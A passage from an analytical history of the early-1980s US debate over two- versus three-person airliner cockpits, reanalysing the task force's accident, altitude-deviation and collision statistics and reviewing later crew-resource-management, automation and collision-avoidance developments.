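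The task force conceded several of the unions' points in its recommendations. It said the FAA should add airline pilots to its certification teams, improve the way pilots rated their workload, and finish its written guidance on deciding crew size. The FAA's flight-test manual did not yet have a chapter on this, so evaluators had been relying on past practice and the general criteria in the regulations. The task force also wanted research on how automation was changing the pilots' job, which it expected to change significantly over the next 20 years. Whatever the crew size, it urged the FAA to give priority to keeping aircraft apart, reduce cockpit distractions, and make sure that airlines trained crews to recognise when a colleague was becoming incapacitated.

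### The union's acceptance and the 767 cockpit

ALPA's leaders accepted the task force's decision, as O'Donnell had promised. Komons was more struck by how easily the members followed, especially United's pilots, who had led the opposition. United's pilots asked the union's executive board to waive the three-pilot rule. On 13 August they ratified a contract that covered both the 737 and the 767, and they agreed to fly the 767 with whatever crew the FAA certified.

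Hopkins thought the decision helped the union in one way, by ending a quarrel that had divided it for years. But it damaged O'Donnell, whose opponents accused him of backing down. His former executive administrator, Jack Bavis, recalled that O'Donnell had never really believed the DC-9 needed a third crew member but had fought for one because the union's constitution required it.

Boeing had already begun building 767s with a flight engineer's station when the task force reported. Airlines then chose the two-person cockpit, and before delivery Boeing converted aircraft it had built for three. United received its first 767, with a two-pilot cockpit, in August 1982, about six months before Boeing had planned to certify that version. Ansett, an Australian airline whose unions insisted on a flight engineer, took its 767s with the third seat.

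## The accident and incident data on two and three crew members

The task force relied partly on the accident record when it declared that a third crew member would not make flying safer. By then, US airlines had flown some jets with two pilots and others with three crew members for about sixteen years. Manufacturers and unions had both searched the record, and each concluded that it supported the crew size they wanted.

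### Choosing which accidents to count

Many airline accidents have nothing to do with the size of the cockpit crew. For example, a third pilot could rarely have prevented turbulence from throwing a flight attendant against the ceiling. Analysts comparing two- and three-member crews therefore removed such accidents first, a step they called normalising the data, but they disagreed about which ones to remove.

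*Summary of Department of Transportation, Federal Aviation Administration 1977-1978 Task Force* (Hay, House and Sulzer, 1978) describes an FAA comparison of five types of jet in US airline service from 1967 to 1976, which the agency later extended to 1979. After excluding accidents that could not have involved the crew in flight, the FAA found a significantly lower accident rate per departure with two crew members than with three. It concluded only that airlines were flying two-person aircraft as safely as three-person aircraft.

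McLucas and colleagues checked the FAA's deletions and found that it had applied its own criteria inconsistently. When they applied the criteria to every accident, they removed another 50, and the accident rate for two-person crews went from lower than the rate for three-person crews to slightly higher, though not significantly. They still agreed with the FAA's basic conclusion, which was vague enough to be consistent with either result.

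In Boeing's worldwide data from 1968 to 1980, two-person jets had significantly lower rates of all accidents, accidents that destroyed the aircraft, and fatal accidents than three-person jets. Boeing reported the same for accidents that it considered crew-caused. R. K. Hinz of Western Airlines, which still flew its 737s with three pilots, had objected that an early version of this study did not follow the causes assigned by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents. Using the NTSB's causes, Hinz found lower rates for three-person crews.

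The pilots' union, ALPA, reasonably complained that Boeing's three-person group included widebody jets, which had more accidents. But ALPA then added several turboprops to the two-person group. This made two-person crews look worse, because the turboprops had a significantly higher rate of crew-related accidents than the two-person jets.

| Analysis | Choice that affected the result | Result |
|---|---|---|
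| FAA, as published | Deleted accidents it judged unrelated to the crew in flight | Two-person rate significantly lower |
| FAA data, corrected by McLucas and colleagues | Deleted 50 more accidents under the same criteria | Two-person rate slightly higher, not significantly |
| Boeing | Used its own classification of crew-caused accidents | Two-person rate significantly lower |
| Hinz | Used the NTSB's causes | Three-person rate lower |
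| ALPA | Added turboprops to the two-person group | Three-person rate lower on short and medium routes |

The analysts did not need to falsify anything to get these results, but they could already see the accidents when they chose their rules. Readers therefore cannot tell how much the analysts' hopes for a particular result influenced that choice. The North Atlantic planners had avoided this problem by setting their error limits before they counted the errors.

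The task force accepted Boeing's data but not its conclusion. It said that in many crew-caused accidents, a third person would have had no time to act, or the captain already had all the information he needed. This is a good objection to Boeing, but it also makes similar accident rates less reassuring. If crew size made no difference in most accidents, including them in the rates would make a real difference in the rest harder to see.

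### The task force's 230 accidents

The task force then started again with an unedited list of all 230 accidents to scheduled US passenger jets between 1971 and 1980. The NTSB counts an event as an accident if the operation of an aircraft kills or seriously injures someone, or if the aircraft suffers substantial damage. The task force classed 74 of the accidents as crew-related because the NTSB had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or a contributing factor.

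| Accident rate, 1971–1980 | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant, and turbulence injuries on Boeing 747s accounted for most of it. The crew-related rates are more relevant, but they conflict, since two-person crews did better per departure and worse per hour.

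McLucas and colleagues did not publish the number of departures or hours behind these rates, or say how the 74 crew-related accidents divided between the two groups. The rates and the totals are enough to reconstruct them. If D2 and D3 are the departures, in millions, with two and three crew members, then:

- 2.86 × D2 + 6.28 × D3 = 230
- 1.46 × D2 + 1.73 × D3 = 74

The solution is about 15.8 million departures with two crew members and 29.4 million with three. Multiplying these by the crew-related accident rates gives about 23 accidents with two and 51 with three. Dividing the accidents by the hourly rates gives about 14.6 million and 53 million flight hours. These are estimates from rounded figures, not published counts. As a check, the task force's separate figures on near-collisions from 1975 to 1980 imply the same ratio of two-person to three-person departures.

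### Why short flights distort the hourly rate

On these figures, the average flight lasted about 55 minutes with two crew members and about 1 hour 50 minutes with three. Crew-related accidents happened most often during take-off and landing, and the two-person jets took off and landed nearly twice as often per hour of flying. If every flight had been equally dangerous, the two-person jets would have had nearly twice as many crew-related accidents per hour as the three-person jets. They actually had about 1.65 times as many.

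The task force rightly preferred the rate per departure for this reason. By that measure, the two-person rate was 0.84 times the three-person rate. Departures are not a perfect measure either, because a crew on a longer flight has more time to make a mistake or get tired. A fair comparison would probably fall between the two ratios, but much closer to the one for departures.

### What "no significant difference" meant

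A significance test starts by assuming the null hypothesis, that there is no difference. TRL's *Hypothesis testing in transport research* explains that the test then determines whether the evidence is strong enough to reject that assumption. The task force used the usual 95% standard, which counts a difference as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time.

If the evidence is too weak to reject the assumption of no difference, the test has not shown that the assumption is true. With few accidents, even a large difference may not be statistically significant. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of ratios reasonably compatible with the data. For counts of 23 and 51, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is √(1/23 + 1/51), or about 0.25, so the interval for the ratio of rates per departure runs from about 0.51 to 1.37. Two-person crews might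 have had about half the crew-related accident rate of three-person crews, or a rate about 37% higher.

The interval per hour runs from about 1.0 to 2.7, so the difference is at the edge of significance. It is just significant in a standard chi-square test on the reconstructed counts, but not with a common correction for small numbers.

If two-person crews had 20% more crew-related accidents per departure, a comparison of this size would have had only about a 12% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. At 1970s traffic levels, that increase would have meant roughly one extra crew-related accident every two years, which most people would want to know about before agreeing to remove a crew member.

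The task force called the two safety records "statistically indistinguishable" and concluded that two-person aircraft were therefore "at least as safe". That does not follow, because the data were also compatible with two-person crews being moderately less safe. Komons, the FAA's historian, more carefully wrote that accidents were so rare, and the sample so small, that nobody could draw a firm conclusion in favour of either crew size.

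By 1981, there was still good evidence that two-pilot jets were not drastically more dangerous than three-crew jets. If their rate of crew-related accidents per departure had been twice as high, the comparison would have had about an 85% chance of detecting the difference.

The comparison was also mostly between different aircraft on different routes, such as a DC-9 on short flights and a 747 crossing an ocean, and more accidents would not have solved that problem. The task force also compared 737s flown by crews of two and three and found no significant difference, but it did not publish the rates. It then read the NTSB's files on the 74 crew-related accidents and learned little. The files described in detail what had happened but not why, and no investigation had considered crew size as a cause, even indirectly. Manufacturers and airlines argued that nobody could conclusively blame an accident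 on the lack of a third crew member, but this was a weak argument if investigators had never looked into it.

### Non-inferiority and the burden of proof

A non-inferiority test starts from the opposite assumption, that the new arrangement is worse than the old one by more than a fixed margin. Proponents of the new arrangement must produce enough evidence to reject that assumption. To do so, they need the whole confidence interval for the difference to fall below the margin.

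If regulators had decided in advance to tolerate at most a 20% increase in crew-related accidents per departure, two-person crews would have failed, because the top of the interval was 1.37, above the limit of 1.2. They would have passed with a margin of 50%. Because the choice of margin can decide the outcome, someone should set it before seeing the data, preferably someone who will not profit from the result.

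The test also needs a margin above zero, so a regulator has to say how much worse would be acceptable. Without that margin, "at least as safe" is very hard to prove, because when two arrangements are exactly equal in safety, the interval will nearly always include some values above 1, however much data there is.

If two- and three-member crews were equally safe, the comparison would have needed about 1,040 crew-related accidents to have an 80% chance of passing with a 20% margin. At the 1970s rate, that many accidents would have taken about 140 years to accumulate. Even a 50% margin would have required about 210 accidents, or 28 years.

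It would have been unreasonable to make manufacturers wait that long. An impossible standard of proof would have kept the third crew member in the cockpit, at the airlines' expense, whether he was useful or not. Researchers who tried to evaluate crew training had the same difficulty, and judged that tying accident rates causally to training was "not an attainable goal" (Flight Safety Foundation, 1990).

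Counting smaller errors would have made the test practical, as it would have on the 737. At the same assumed rate of one altitude error per thousand flights, a non-inferiority test with a 20% margin would have needed about 470,000 flights with each crew size. The two-person jets made that many flights in under four months. The FAA would have needed radar or flight recorders to count the errors, and would still have had to compare crews on similar aircraft and routes. It would also have had to assume that crews who make fewer small errors have fewer accidents, which is plausible but not certain.

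The unions could not show from the accident data that two-person crews were less safe, and the manufacturers could not rule out that such crews were more than 20% less safe. The outcome therefore depended on who had the burden of proof, which the task force had in effect placed on the unions. It would have been fairer to ask the manufacturers for evidence on errors.

### Reports of altitude deviations

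An altitude deviation occurs when an aircraft flies at an altitude that the controller did not assign (Pope, 1993, *Research Identifies Common Errors Behind Altitude Deviations*). In a typical case, the crew forgets to level off in a climb. A third person watching the altimeter might catch this, so these errors are a better test of monitoring than accidents.

The task force examined reports that pilots and controllers had sent to NASA's voluntary Aviation Safety Reporting System between May 1978 and June 1980. It found 282 altitude deviations, 149 of them on two-engined aircraft. The reports had no code for crew size, so the task force worked it out from clues in the text, such as the route or what each crew member was doing. It could do this for 86 of the 149 reports.

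It divided the other 63 according to traffic, since three-person 737s made about 10% of the departures by two-engined jets. It then found, as ALPA had, that two-person crews very probably had a significantly higher reporting rate. The task force also agreed that two-person crews reported more problems with distractions.

These errors could be serious. *Crossing-Restriction Altitude Deviations on SIDs and STARs* (McElhatton, Drew and Buchanan, 1997) cited a 1982 study in which the average reported deviation was 1,080 feet. If the deviations followed the exponential distribution that the study found, about 40% of them exceeded 1,000 feet, which was the normal vertical distance between aircraft below 29,000 feet.

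The task force gave three reasons for not relying on the altitude reports. It had inferred the crew sizes, the reports were voluntary and unverified, and the difference did not appear in the accident or violation rates.

The first reason is fair, but the task force could have dealt with it by publishing the result for the 86 reports in which it knew the crew size. The second is more serious. *The Effect of Interruptions on Flight Crew Performance*, a later study of reports to the same system, treats bias as the main shortcoming of such reports. Two-person crews may have reported more errors because many of their pilots belonged to a union campaigning for a third pilot. A three-person crew, however, has an extra person who may notice and report a deviation, which would bias the figures the other way, and nobody measured either effect.

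The third reason is the weakest. The accident data could not reliably reveal a moderate difference, so the lack of one means little. The violation data leaned the same way as the altitude reports. From 1975 to 1979, the FAA took final action on 33 cases in which two-person crews had disobeyed air traffic control, and on 50 with three-person crews. Given the reconstructed ratio of departures, the two-person rate per departure was about 23% higher, with a 95% interval from roughly 20% lower to 90% higher. This estimate is rough because some of the violations happened on training or cargo flights, which the departure figures leave out.

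Together, the reports gave the FAA a good reason to count altitude deviations properly. The task force recommended only serious consideration of the reports' implications for cockpit design, certification and crew procedures.

### Who saw the other aircraft

In the same NASA reports, the third person was the first to see the other aircraft in 37% of the near-collisions where someone saw it in time. Three equally good lookouts would each have been first about 33% of the time, so the third person did about as well as a pilot despite a worse view.

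But as in the United study, one of the pilots might have noticed the aircraft a moment later, so the third person was essential in at most 37% of these cases, and possibly far fewer. The reports also leave out aircraft that nobody saw, and those cases would be the most useful for judging the value of an extra lookout.

The task force discounted the sightings partly because the reports were unverified. It also said the third person's view was limited, collisions were rare and the accident data showed no benefit. US airline jets had 12 mid-air collisions between 1967 and 1979. The task force excluded three that the crew could not have avoided and one involving a DC-9 with an extra captain in the jump seat. That left three collisions with two-person crews (0.220 per million departures) and five with three-person crews (0.207 per million).

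With so few collisions, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about a quarter to more than four. The task force admitted that the numbers were too small for statistical significance, but still cited the lack of support in the accident data as a reason to doubt the value of a third lookout. The data could not have supported the union's claim even if a third lookout had prevented half of all collisions.

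Near-collision reports were ambiguous too. Three-person crews filed about 25 per million departures, against 15 for two-person crews, although the rates per flight hour were almost equal. The higher rate per departure could mean that three-person crews met more traffic on their longer flights, or that the third person noticed aircraft that two pilots would have missed.

The task force's better argument was that the FAA was developing electronic collision warnings, which would work in haze and at angles no crew member could see. But the FAA expected the more capable version to take four years to reach production, and airlines were already flying the DC-9-80.

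### Faulty approaches and sick crew members

The manufacturers' side cited an NTSB study of 17 approach and landing accidents, 12 of which involved three-person crews. The third person warned the pilot that the aircraft had strayed from its correct path in only two of those 12 accidents.

This shows that a third crew member often fails to speak up, but not how often his warnings prevent accidents. If he gives a warning and the pilot corrects the approach, there is usually no accident to study. The task force also did not report in how many of the five accidents with two-person crews the second pilot gave a warning, so we cannot compare those crews with the two out of 12.

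The failures may have had more to do with how airlines assigned the work. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s) A-76-122* (1976), a letter to FAA head McLucas, probably drew on the same study. Almost every mishap it described happened after the crew had seen the ground or the runway, while they were switching from instruments to the view outside. In poor visibility that view was unreliable, so someone had to keep watching the instruments until landing. The NTSB wanted airlines to give that job to a specific crew member, who could have been the third crew member or, in a two-pilot crew, the pilot who was not flying.

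The records on incapacitation were the strongest evidence for two-person crews. The task force found 84 cases on US airlines between 1962 and 1980, and no known case had led to a fatal accident on the airlines' certified routes. From 1971 to 1980 there were 49 cases with three-person crews and ten with two-person crews, and the three-person rate was 1.3 times as high per hour flown. Hours are the right measure because people can fall ill at any point in a flight. A three-person crew should have about 1.5 times as many cases because it has 1.5 times as many people. Each crew member was therefore about as likely to fall ill in either kind of cockpit.

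The remaining pilot had landed safely even after a colleague collapsed late in an approach. The task force concluded that, on domestic flights, incapacitation was no more dangerous with a crew of two than with a crew of three. It did not extend that finding to long flights over water, where the remaining pilot might have to fly alone for hours.

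## What two-person cockpits showed after 1982

Two-pilot jets were already common when the 767 entered service in 1982. Aircraft with two-person crews made up about 24% of the scheduled US airline fleet in 1980, according to McLucas and colleagues. The Boeing 747-400, the largest airliner then flying, entered service in 1989 with a two-pilot cockpit. No major Western manufacturer has since designed an airliner with a flight engineer's station.

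It is hard to tell from the accident record whether flight engineers had been preventing many accidents. If they had, the record should eventually have shown it, but so much else about flying changed in the same years that the effect of removing them is difficult to separate out. Nobody set up a comparison that would have made this easier.

### Five flights

Five flights illustrate how an extra person helps or fails to help. They can't show how often, because people remember them for being extraordinary.

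On 29 December 1972, Eastern Air Lines flight 401 was approaching Miami when the light that should have confirmed the nose wheel was down did not come on. The Lockheed TriStar had a crew of three, and a maintenance specialist was riding in the cockpit. The crew levelled off at 2,000 feet on autopilot and worked on the light. The captain sent the flight engineer into the compartment below to look for the nose wheel, and the specialist joined him. Dismukes, Young and Sumwalt recount that nobody noticed someone had accidentally bumped the autopilot off. A chime sounded when the aircraft had drifted 250 feet low, but no one reacted. The aircraft descended into the Everglades, killing 101 of the 176 people aboard.

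Any of the four could have watched the altimeter if the captain had given someone that job. But the crash does not show that two people would have done better, because without an engineer to send below, one of the pilots might have left his seat.

On United Airlines flight 173, the flight engineer did notice that fuel was running low. On 28 December 1978 the crew felt a thump as the landing gear came down near Portland, Oregon, and the captain kept the DC-8 circling for about an hour while they investigated. When he proposed staying up another fifteen minutes, the engineer warned that this would leave them very low on fuel. The captain carried on, the plane ran out of fuel, and the crash killed ten of the 189 people aboard. US investigators blamed the captain for not responding to his crew's warnings. They also found that the first officer and engineer had either failed to grasp how serious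 the shortage was or failed to make it clear to him.

The best argument for a larger crew is United flight 232. On 19 July 1989 the tail engine of this DC-10 burst, and the fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems, which left the pilots without working flight controls. An off-duty DC-10 instructor travelling as a passenger steered with the throttles of the two remaining engines, while the crew of three handled the controls, the radio and the checklists. The aircraft broke up on landing at Sioux City, Iowa, and 184 of the 296 people aboard survived. Investigators concluded from simulator trials that nobody could have landed the damaged aircraft safely on a runway.

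All four people in that cockpit had plenty to do, but the man working the throttles was there by luck, and a rule requiring three crew members would not have put him there. The manufacturer later modified the hydraulics so that pilots would keep some control after similar damage, whatever the size of the crew.

Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380 certified for two pilots, had five in the cockpit when an engine burst after take-off from Singapore on 4 November 2010. The three extra pilots were a relief pilot, a captain training as an examiner, and the pilot supervising him. The burst engine damaged many other systems, and Australian investigators reported that the crew needed about 50 minutes to work through the first set of procedures that the aircraft's computers displayed. The relief pilot went into the cabin to inspect the damage while the others kept working. All 469 people aboard survived.

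Two pilots would have had to do more of this work one task at a time. They might still have managed, because the aircraft remained controllable and had enough fuel to circle. Extra people probably help most in an emergency like this one, which was complicated but slow. When birds disabled both engines of a US Airways Airbus in 2009, its two pilots had less than four minutes before they landed it on the Hudson River, and a third pilot would have had little time to help.

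Of the five cases, Helios Airways flight 522 is the strongest argument for a flight engineer. Before the Boeing 737 left Cyprus on 14 August 2005, mechanics had switched its pressurisation to manual for a test and left it there. Greek investigators found that the two pilots missed the setting in their checks before and after take-off. As the cabin air thinned, a horn sounded. The pilots apparently took it for a warning about the take-off settings, which used the same sound. They lost consciousness while trying to solve the problem by radio, and all 121 people aboard died.

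On airliners with a flight engineer's station, the engineer normally set and watched the pressurisation, so he would have had a good chance of noticing the wrong setting. An observer in the jump seat, like the third pilot on early 737s, would have had a smaller chance. Either would have passed out with the pilots if nobody had identified the fault before the air became too thin. In 2011 the FAA ordered separate warning lights for older 737s so pilots could tell the two warnings apart.

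### The NTSB's study of 37 accidents

The flights suggest that noticing an error and getting someone to correct it are separate problems. The NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) is the most detailed attempt to count failures of both kinds. US airlines flying larger aircraft had 293 accidents from 1978 to 1990. The NTSB carried out major investigations of 75 and blamed the crew, at least in part, in 37, including United 173. (One of the 37 was technically an incident.)

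A reviewer compared the investigation records with the airlines' procedures and listed 302 crew errors, including omissions. If a colleague should have caught an error and did not, the reviewer counted that as another error, a failure to monitor or challenge.

There were 70 of these failures, in 31 of the 37 accidents. In 53 of the 70, the unchallenged error was one the NTSB named as a cause of the accident. In 19 accidents, the failure followed the last such error, often when the crew had a final chance to recover. The NTSB could not tell from the records whether the colleague had missed the error or had noticed it and stayed silent.

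| Crew member | Accidents with this person aboard | Errors of all kinds | Failures to monitor or challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain | 37 | 168 | 10 |
| First officer | 37 | 119 | 54 |
| Flight engineer | 15 | 15 | 6 |

An engineer facing his own panel had fewer chances to make a flying error, and airlines made the first officer mainly responsible for monitoring the captain, so the engineers' low numbers don't show that they were good monitors.

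Fifteen of the accidents the NTSB studied involved three-person crews. Only six of all the accidents were free of monitoring failures, so at least nine of those 15 crews had one. The NTSB did not set out to compare crew sizes, but a third person did not guarantee that somebody would catch the error and speak up.

However, like the NTSB's earlier study of approach accidents, this one cannot show how often a warning worked, because those flights landed normally.

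The counts also can't show which crews were safer. Judging by the aircraft types, 15 of the accidents involved two-person jets and ten involved three-person jets. The accident rates would be equal if two-person jets made 60% of the departures. McLucas and colleagues noted that aircraft with two-person crews made about 42% of scheduled passenger departures in 1980, and that share was growing. Even with the correct share for the whole period, 25 accidents would be too few to detect anything but a very large difference in accident rates.

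The study is more informative about which crews had trouble. Captains and first officers normally take turns flying, so we would expect the captain to have been flying in about half of the 37 accidents, but he was flying in 30. The NTSB then excluded accidents in which something such as bad weather might have led the captain to take over, and he was flying in 13 of the remaining 15. By chance alone, the captain would be flying in 13 or more of 15 accidents about once in 270 times. The NTSB declined to draw a conclusion, but a likely explanation is that it is harder for a first officer to challenge a captain than for a captain to correct a first officer.

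The most common unchallenged error was a captain's failure to change a plan, such as continuing an unstable approach when he should have climbed away and tried again. This kind of error is hard to challenge because there is no particular moment when the first officer has to speak up, so he can always wait a few more seconds in the hope that the captain will act.

Seven of the 16 crews for which the NTSB had data were also on their first flight together. The NTSB estimated that only about 3% to 11% of flights at four airlines it surveyed had a newly paired crew. This fits a NASA simulator experiment, published by Clayton Foushee and colleagues in 1986, in which pilots who had recently flown together made fewer serious errors than pilots who had not. An airline could act on that finding by changing its schedules, without adding anyone to the cockpit.

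### Crew resource management

After United 173, investigators asked the FAA to have airlines teach captains to make better use of their crews, and teach other crew members to be more assertive. NASA held a workshop on the subject in San Francisco in June 1979, and airlines began to develop what became known as crew resource management (CRM), which trains crews to communicate, share work and make decisions. It teaches junior pilots how to question a captain, and captains how to invite and respond to questions.

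By 1993 the FAA was recommending a three-part programme. Pilots first learned the ideas in a classroom, then practised as a full crew on realistic simulated flights and watched recordings of themselves. Instructors and managers were supposed to reinforce the habits afterwards, because researchers had found that attitudes tended to slip back without further training.

The NTSB pointed out that if the pilot at the controls flew well in simulator practice, his colleague had nothing to challenge. It suggested telling the flying pilot to make a mistake on purpose, to see whether the other would speak up. It admitted that this could teach bad habits but thought the benefit outweighed the risk.

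An invented example shows why this training could help more than adding a third crew member. Suppose a first officer notices 80% of the captain's errors, and the captain responds to half of the warnings. The crew then corrects 40% of the errors. Now suppose an engineer joins them and also notices 80%, independently of the first officer. Together they notice 96%, but if the captain still responds only half the time, the crew corrects 48%. If the airline keeps two people and trains the captain to respond to 90% of warnings, the crew corrects 72%.

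But the training also helps three-person crews. With the trained captain and the engineer aboard, the same calculation gives 86%. Even if CRM more than made up for the loss of the third person, that loss may still have done some harm.

Nobody measured either effect well enough to put numbers into this calculation. Helmreich, Chidester and colleagues (1990), in *How Effective is Cockpit Resource Management Training*, remarked that people had been asking since 1979 whether the training worked. The captain of United 232 gave the training much of the credit for his crew's performance. His opinion deserves some weight, but he could not know how the same people would have behaved without it.

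### Workload and errors in the new cockpits

The argument for two pilots had rested largely on workload, which researchers later studied in airline service. *Workload in the Glass Cockpit* (Roscoe, 1992) describes a study at Britannia Airways, a British airline for which Roscoe was a medical consultant. A "glass cockpit" has electronic screens in place of most of the dials. Twelve pilots rated their workload on a ten-point scale while flying the older 737-200 and again after converting to the 767. An observer in the cockpit also rated their workload, and a recorder tracked each pilot's heart rate.

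Over 73 flights, workload was almost always noticeably lower in the 767. But 32 of the 37 pilots whom Roscoe's team interviewed said the 767 had often been harder work at first, and this became unusual only after about six months. The team also put seven pilots through emergencies in a simulator. The highest workload rating, 7, came during a single-engine approach and landing in severe turbulence. Roscoe judged it extremely unlikely that an emergency would overwhelm two well-trained pilots.

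These results support the manufacturers on workload, at least at one well-run airline. But both aircraft had two pilots, so the study could not show what a third would have added. It also found that automation could move work from the pilot flying to the second pilot, who had to make selections on the computer. In a simulated engine fire on take-off, the second pilot's overall ratings ran from 4 to 5.5 and the flying pilot's from 3.5 to 5. The second pilot is also responsible for monitoring and catching errors, and can get busier even when the average workload across the cockpit falls.

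American pilots were less sure that their workload had fallen. In *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, Wiener (1989) reported a three-year study of crews flying the Boeing 757 at two US airlines. The pilots were enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about its effect on workload and errors. About half said that automation had not reduced their work. Roscoe objected that the questionnaire had asked them to agree or disagree that automation "does not reduce total workload since there is more to monitor now", which gave them a reason to agree. His criticism is fair, but his own method was also limited because his pilots were rating aircraft their employer had just bought.

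In *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, Wiener summarised the findings in slides that included the line "Two vs. three pilots still at issue". He also reported that pilots spent less time looking outside near airports, where traffic was heaviest. The unions had wanted a third crew member partly to look out for other aircraft, and the new equipment was apparently drawing the remaining two pilots' attention to the screens.

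About a decade later, Hutchins, Holder and Hayward asked 757 and 767 pilots at another US airline similar questions for *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*. The answers were very close to those Wiener got, although pilots grew more comfortable with automation as they gained experience. Such surveys help find problems, but pilots can't report errors that nobody in the cockpit noticed.

A NASA simulator experiment did measure performance, comparing airline crews flying the traditional DC-9-30 with crews flying the MD-88, a glass-cockpit descendant of the DC-9-80. *The impact of cockpit automation on crew coordination and communication. Volume 1* reports that the differences were generally small but, where they existed, favoured the DC-9-30. The MD-88 crews did not do better on any measure, and they rated their own workload higher. Crews of both aircraft made errors of similar severity.

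The experiment varied automation but kept the crew at two, so it did not test crew size. It does weaken one premise of the case for smaller crews, that more automation reduces work and mistakes. Roscoe found a clear reduction in workload on the 767, but in this experiment workload was higher on the MD-88, so the benefit probably depends on the cockpit and on how the airline trains crews to use it.

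Automation also changed which errors a second person could catch. A pilot can see the other turn a large knob or move a lever, but the NTSB pointed out that one pilot cannot easily see what the other types into the flight computer. Some pilots disagreed. In Flight Safety Foundation's *Advanced Cockpit Technology In the Real World* (1991), Harry Orlady, a retired United captain, drew on interviews with 92 pilots from 13 US airlines. A few said they needed to talk less because the panel showed what their colleague had selected. Orlady replied that a display is one-way communication, because the pilot who makes the selection gets no confirmation that the other has read it.

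The FAA set up a team to examine such problems and published a report (FAA, 1996) covering, among other things, how crews managed automation and kept track of what the aircraft was doing. According to the research organisation MITRE, incorrect settings appeared in 28% of the reports the team analysed and were a primary factor in three-quarters of those. These errors were often linked to poor monitoring, as when a wrong entry went unnoticed and caused trouble later. A 2013 follow-up by the FAA and industry found that pilots still made data-entry errors and misunderstood which mode the automation was in. It also found that pilots regularly dealt with faults and surprises before they became dangerous, and that the aviation system relied on them to do so.

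So two-person crews were still missing errors that cross-checks are meant to catch. But three-person crews had missed such errors too, as the crew of the Korean Air Lines 747 did in 1983. Neither FAA report measured how many of these errors a third person would have caught.

### Why falling accident rates don't settle it

US airline flying became much safer while two-person cockpits were spreading. The NTSB cited a passenger death rate of 0.42 per million boardings in 1970–78, 0.30 in 1979–85 and 0.18 in 1986–88. This is good evidence that two-person crews did not make flying dramatically more dangerous, but because other changes were pushing the rate down, it does not show that removing the third person was harmless.

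In December 1974 the FAA ordered airlines to install equipment that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. Midair collision warnings arrived in the early 1990s, and from the late 1990s better ground-warning equipment compared the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain. Engines also failed less often, simulators became more realistic, and airlines introduced CRM. Each of these changes could have prevented accidents regardless of crew size.

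The death rate fell by 57% between the first and last of the NTSB's periods. If smaller crews had raised the risk on every flight by 20%, other improvements would have had to reduce it by 64% to produce the same fall. Nobody knows independently how much those improvements reduced the risk, so the overall rate can't show whether smaller crews raised it.

Comparing accidents by generation of aircraft has the same weakness. Newer jets have had lower accident rates than older ones, but they also differ in their engines, displays, warning systems and structure, as well as their crew. Richer airlines tend to be the first to fly the newest aircraft, and the oldest often end up carrying cargo for poorer airlines.

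The 747 offers a closer comparison because all its models were large four-engined aircraft that flew similar long routes. Earlier models had a flight engineer and the 747-400 did not, but the 747-400 also had a new cockpit and newer engines. On long flights it carried relief pilots, as the 1981 task force had said two-person aircraft should on flights of more than about eight hours. A 747-400 crossing the Pacific might therefore have had four pilots aboard, so comparing it with earlier models would not always have meant comparing two crew members with three.

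The best study would have compared both models at a single airline, on the same routes in the same years, and counted missed altitudes and unstable approaches instead of crashes. British Airways flew both models in the 1990s and routinely analysed its flight recorder data, but it does not appear to have published a comparison by crew size.

The 767 offered another chance to compare crew sizes, because Ansett in Australia flew it with three people in the cockpit while other airlines used two. Ansett started with only five 767s, far too few to compare accidents. At five flights a day each, they would have made about 24,000 flights in under three years, roughly the number a 737 study would have needed to detect a doubling of altitude errors. A similar airline would have had to supply the two-person figures. Differences between the airlines would have complicated the result, though much less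 than the differences between a DC-9 and a 747.

### What became of the 1981 recommendations

The presidential task force had argued that equipment, training and rules would address some of the dangers the unions described better than a third crew member would. The argument was reasonable, but it depended on those measures being adopted, and the task force did not make the smaller crew conditional on any of them.

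Collision avoidance technology mattered most, because the task force had partly relied on it when dismissing the third person's value as a lookout. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) detects signals from other aircraft's transponders, which are radios that respond automatically to radar. TCAS I warns pilots about nearby traffic, and TCAS II also gives instructions to climb or descend. McLucas and colleagues report that in June 1981 the FAA estimated TCAS I could be in production in 36 months and TCAS II in 48.

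In August 1986, more than a year after the date implied for TCAS II, a small aircraft and an Aeromexico airliner collided over Cerritos, California, and 82 people died. Congress ordered the equipment in 1987, FlightGlobal reported. *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) Transition Program* (1990) gives the original deadline as December 1991 for all airliners with more than 30 seats. The FAA's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (1989) turned the order into a rule. Regulators then extended the deadline. According to a copy of the rule at Pilotfriend, airlines had to equip half of the aircraft by 30 December 1991 and the rest by 30 December 1993.

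Production and installation are different milestones, so the FAA's estimate was not simply wrong by eight years. Testing also took time. Piedmont alone flew about 2,000 hours of evaluation flights, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. But passengers benefited only after installation, which took twelve and a half years from the task force's report. The FAA's *Air carrier certification and operations* states that Congress extended the requirement to large cargo aircraft only in 2000, with a deadline at the end of 2002 and a possible two-year extension.

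The Cerritos airliner was a DC-9 with two pilots, but a third might not have seen the small aircraft. The Boeing 727 in the 1978 collision over San Diego had a crew of three and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. They had been told about the small aircraft ahead but lost sight of it. Cerritos is better evidence for another of the task force's recommendations, that all aircraft in heavily used airspace carry transponders that report altitude. The small aircraft at Cerritos had a transponder that did not report altitude, and the FAA made altitude-reporting transponders compulsory around the busiest airports only in 1989.

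| Measure | The task force's position in 1981 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance equipment | Give the programme for keeping aircraft apart the FAA's highest priority | In all large US passenger airliners by the end of 1993 |
| Altitude-reporting transponders | Require them in heavily travelled airspace | Compulsory around the busiest airports from 1989 |
| Written guidance on minimum crew | Give it high priority | Issued in February 1993 |
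| Training in crew coordination | Praised airlines' voluntary programmes | Compulsory for US airline pilots from March 1998 |
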